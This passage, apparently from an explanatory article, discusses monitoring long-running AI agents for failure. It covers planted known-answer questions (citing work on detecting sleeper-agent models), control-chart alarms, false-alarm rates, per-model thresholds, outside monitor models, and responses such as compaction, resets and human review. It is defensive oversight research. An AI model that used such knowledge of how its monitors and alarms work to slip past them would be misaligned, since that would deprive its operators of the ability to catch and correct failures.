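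An operator can measure accuracy during the run by planting questions whose answers are already known. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) adds two to each prompt to detect models that someone has tampered with. Its questions, such as "What is 2+2?", would probably stay easy in any context, so the billing operator would do better to ask about customers whose status is already known, and to make some answers depend on notes from the first hour. Some questions should have no answer or contain a false premise, since Claude Haiku and GLM 4.7 failed in different ways. Asking the planted questions in a copy of the context would keep them from affecting the real run.

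The operator can chart these results too. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) describes charts for outcomes that are either right or wrong. Hospitals have used such charts to detect a rise in the death rate among a surgeon's patients.

Suppose that in short contexts the billing agent's confidence averages 92% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that it answers 95% of planted questions correctly. The operator checks two alarms every 50 steps:

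- The confidence alarm goes off if the average over the last 50 steps is more than 2.5 standard errors from 92%, which means below 88.5% or above 95.5%.
- The question alarm goes off if the agent gets at least three of ten planted questions wrong.

The table gives the chance of an alarm at each check, assuming independent steps and questions.

| What happens in the long context | Confidence alarm | Question alarm |
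|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy falls to 80%, confidence falls to 87% | 85% | 32% |
| Accuracy falls to 80%, confidence stays at 92% | 1.2% | 32% |

In a run of 500 steps with ten checks, each alarm has an 11 or 12% chance of a false alarm. The confidence alarm is much faster when confidence falls, but when confidence stays at 92%, only the planted questions can reveal the problem, with about a 70% chance of doing so within three checks (150 steps).

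If neighbouring steps are so alike that 50 of them contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, the confidence alarm's false-alarm rate rises from 12% to about 70% per run. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when failures are rare. If 10 runs in 100 go wrong and the original alarm, with its 12% rate, catches all of them, it will also go off in about 11 of the other 90, so about half of all alarms will be false.

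The operator therefore has to check the false-alarm rate on real runs that went well. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested similar charts on clinical risk models, found that all 27 false alarms at one threshold came from the same cohort, one of three. It recommends choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and setting the threshold with data from the population the alarm will monitor.

### Which direction counts as a warning

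The same change in a signal can predict failure in one model and success in another. Li and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well high perplexity, averaged over a run, predicted failure. A value below 0.5 means perplexity tended to be higher in the runs that succeeded.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
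| GLM-4.7 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

An alarm for high perplexity would work moderately well for GLM-4.7 but would mostly flag DeepSeek's successful runs. Flagging low perplexity instead would raise the AUROC for DeepSeek from 0.27 to 0.73. Neither alarm helps much for Kimi. An operator needs graded runs to learn which case applies to a given model.

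Abstention has the same problem. Claude Haiku refused more questions as its context grew, while GLM 4.7 at first fabricated fewer answers. A control chart with upper and lower limits detects a change in either direction but doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

Thresholds also need to fit the model. When Vasudev and colleagues recalibrated their monitor's predictions with temperature scaling, the best temperature was 1.05 for runs by MiniMax-M2.1 and 8.81 for runs by GLM-4.7, so the same raw score implied very different chances of failure. Wang and colleagues' monitor worked on three models it had not seen in training, but they chose a new threshold for each one. A new version of a model may also need new settings, just as Anthropic no longer needed its context resets with Claude Opus 4.5.

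### What to do when the alarm goes off

Summarizing the context is the easiest response to a warning, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that it is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. But summarizing can harm a run that was going well. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can finish a task after compaction, the best of 12 models succeeded 68.5% of the time and the average was 56.7%.

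Compaction can cause problems besides lost facts. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents lost track of where they were in a task after compaction, even though they could look up earlier information. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's work in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. If the billing agent was unsure whether account 70413 was closed and the summary lists it as open, compaction has removed the doubt without resolving it. The operator would also need a new confidence baseline after compaction, because the new format alone can shift confidence.

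Deleting old tool output is cheaper than summarizing it and often works as well. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of software problems with deletion and 53.8% with summaries. But deletion can remove information the agent still needs. The billing agent read the note about closed accounts in the first hour, so that note would be among the first things deleted. The operator would have to protect it or have the agent reread the file.

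After a full reset, the next agent has only the information in the handoff. Anthropic found that the resets it used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also added complexity, tokens and delay to every run. Anthropic did not use an alarm based on model confidence to trigger these resets.

A system can also respond by reading more, as UT-ACA does when a token looks uncertain. On short test biographies, Zhou and colleagues found that UT-ACA was nearly as accurate as a larger fixed context budget (99.1% compared with 99.8%) while using 40% less context. Rereading a file before an important command would take the billing agent little extra work, but nobody has tested this with a confidence alarm in a long run.

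A second model can monitor the run without adding anything to the agent's context. Li and colleagues' outside monitor predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did until the run ended, and Wang and colleagues' monitor saved tokens on all four models they tested. The monitor needn't be large. Vasudev and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter monitor did no better than their 0.6-billion-parameter one, probably because the training data was too narrow. The main risk is letting the monitor interrupt the agent, which lowered success on most of the easier tasks in Vasudev and colleagues' study.

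Handing the run to a person has the least evidence. The tests of AUQ, BrowseConf and the coding monitor all left recovery to an agent, so they can't show how often a person would find the mistake or how long it would take. Pausing has one clear advantage over stopping the run, because a false alarm then takes some of the person's time but the agent can continue where it left off. With the halfway alarm from the research runs, though, the person would have to inspect 57 of every 100 runs, and 18 of those would turn out to have nothing wrong. The billing operator could reduce this work by pausing only when an alarm coincides with an irreversible command.
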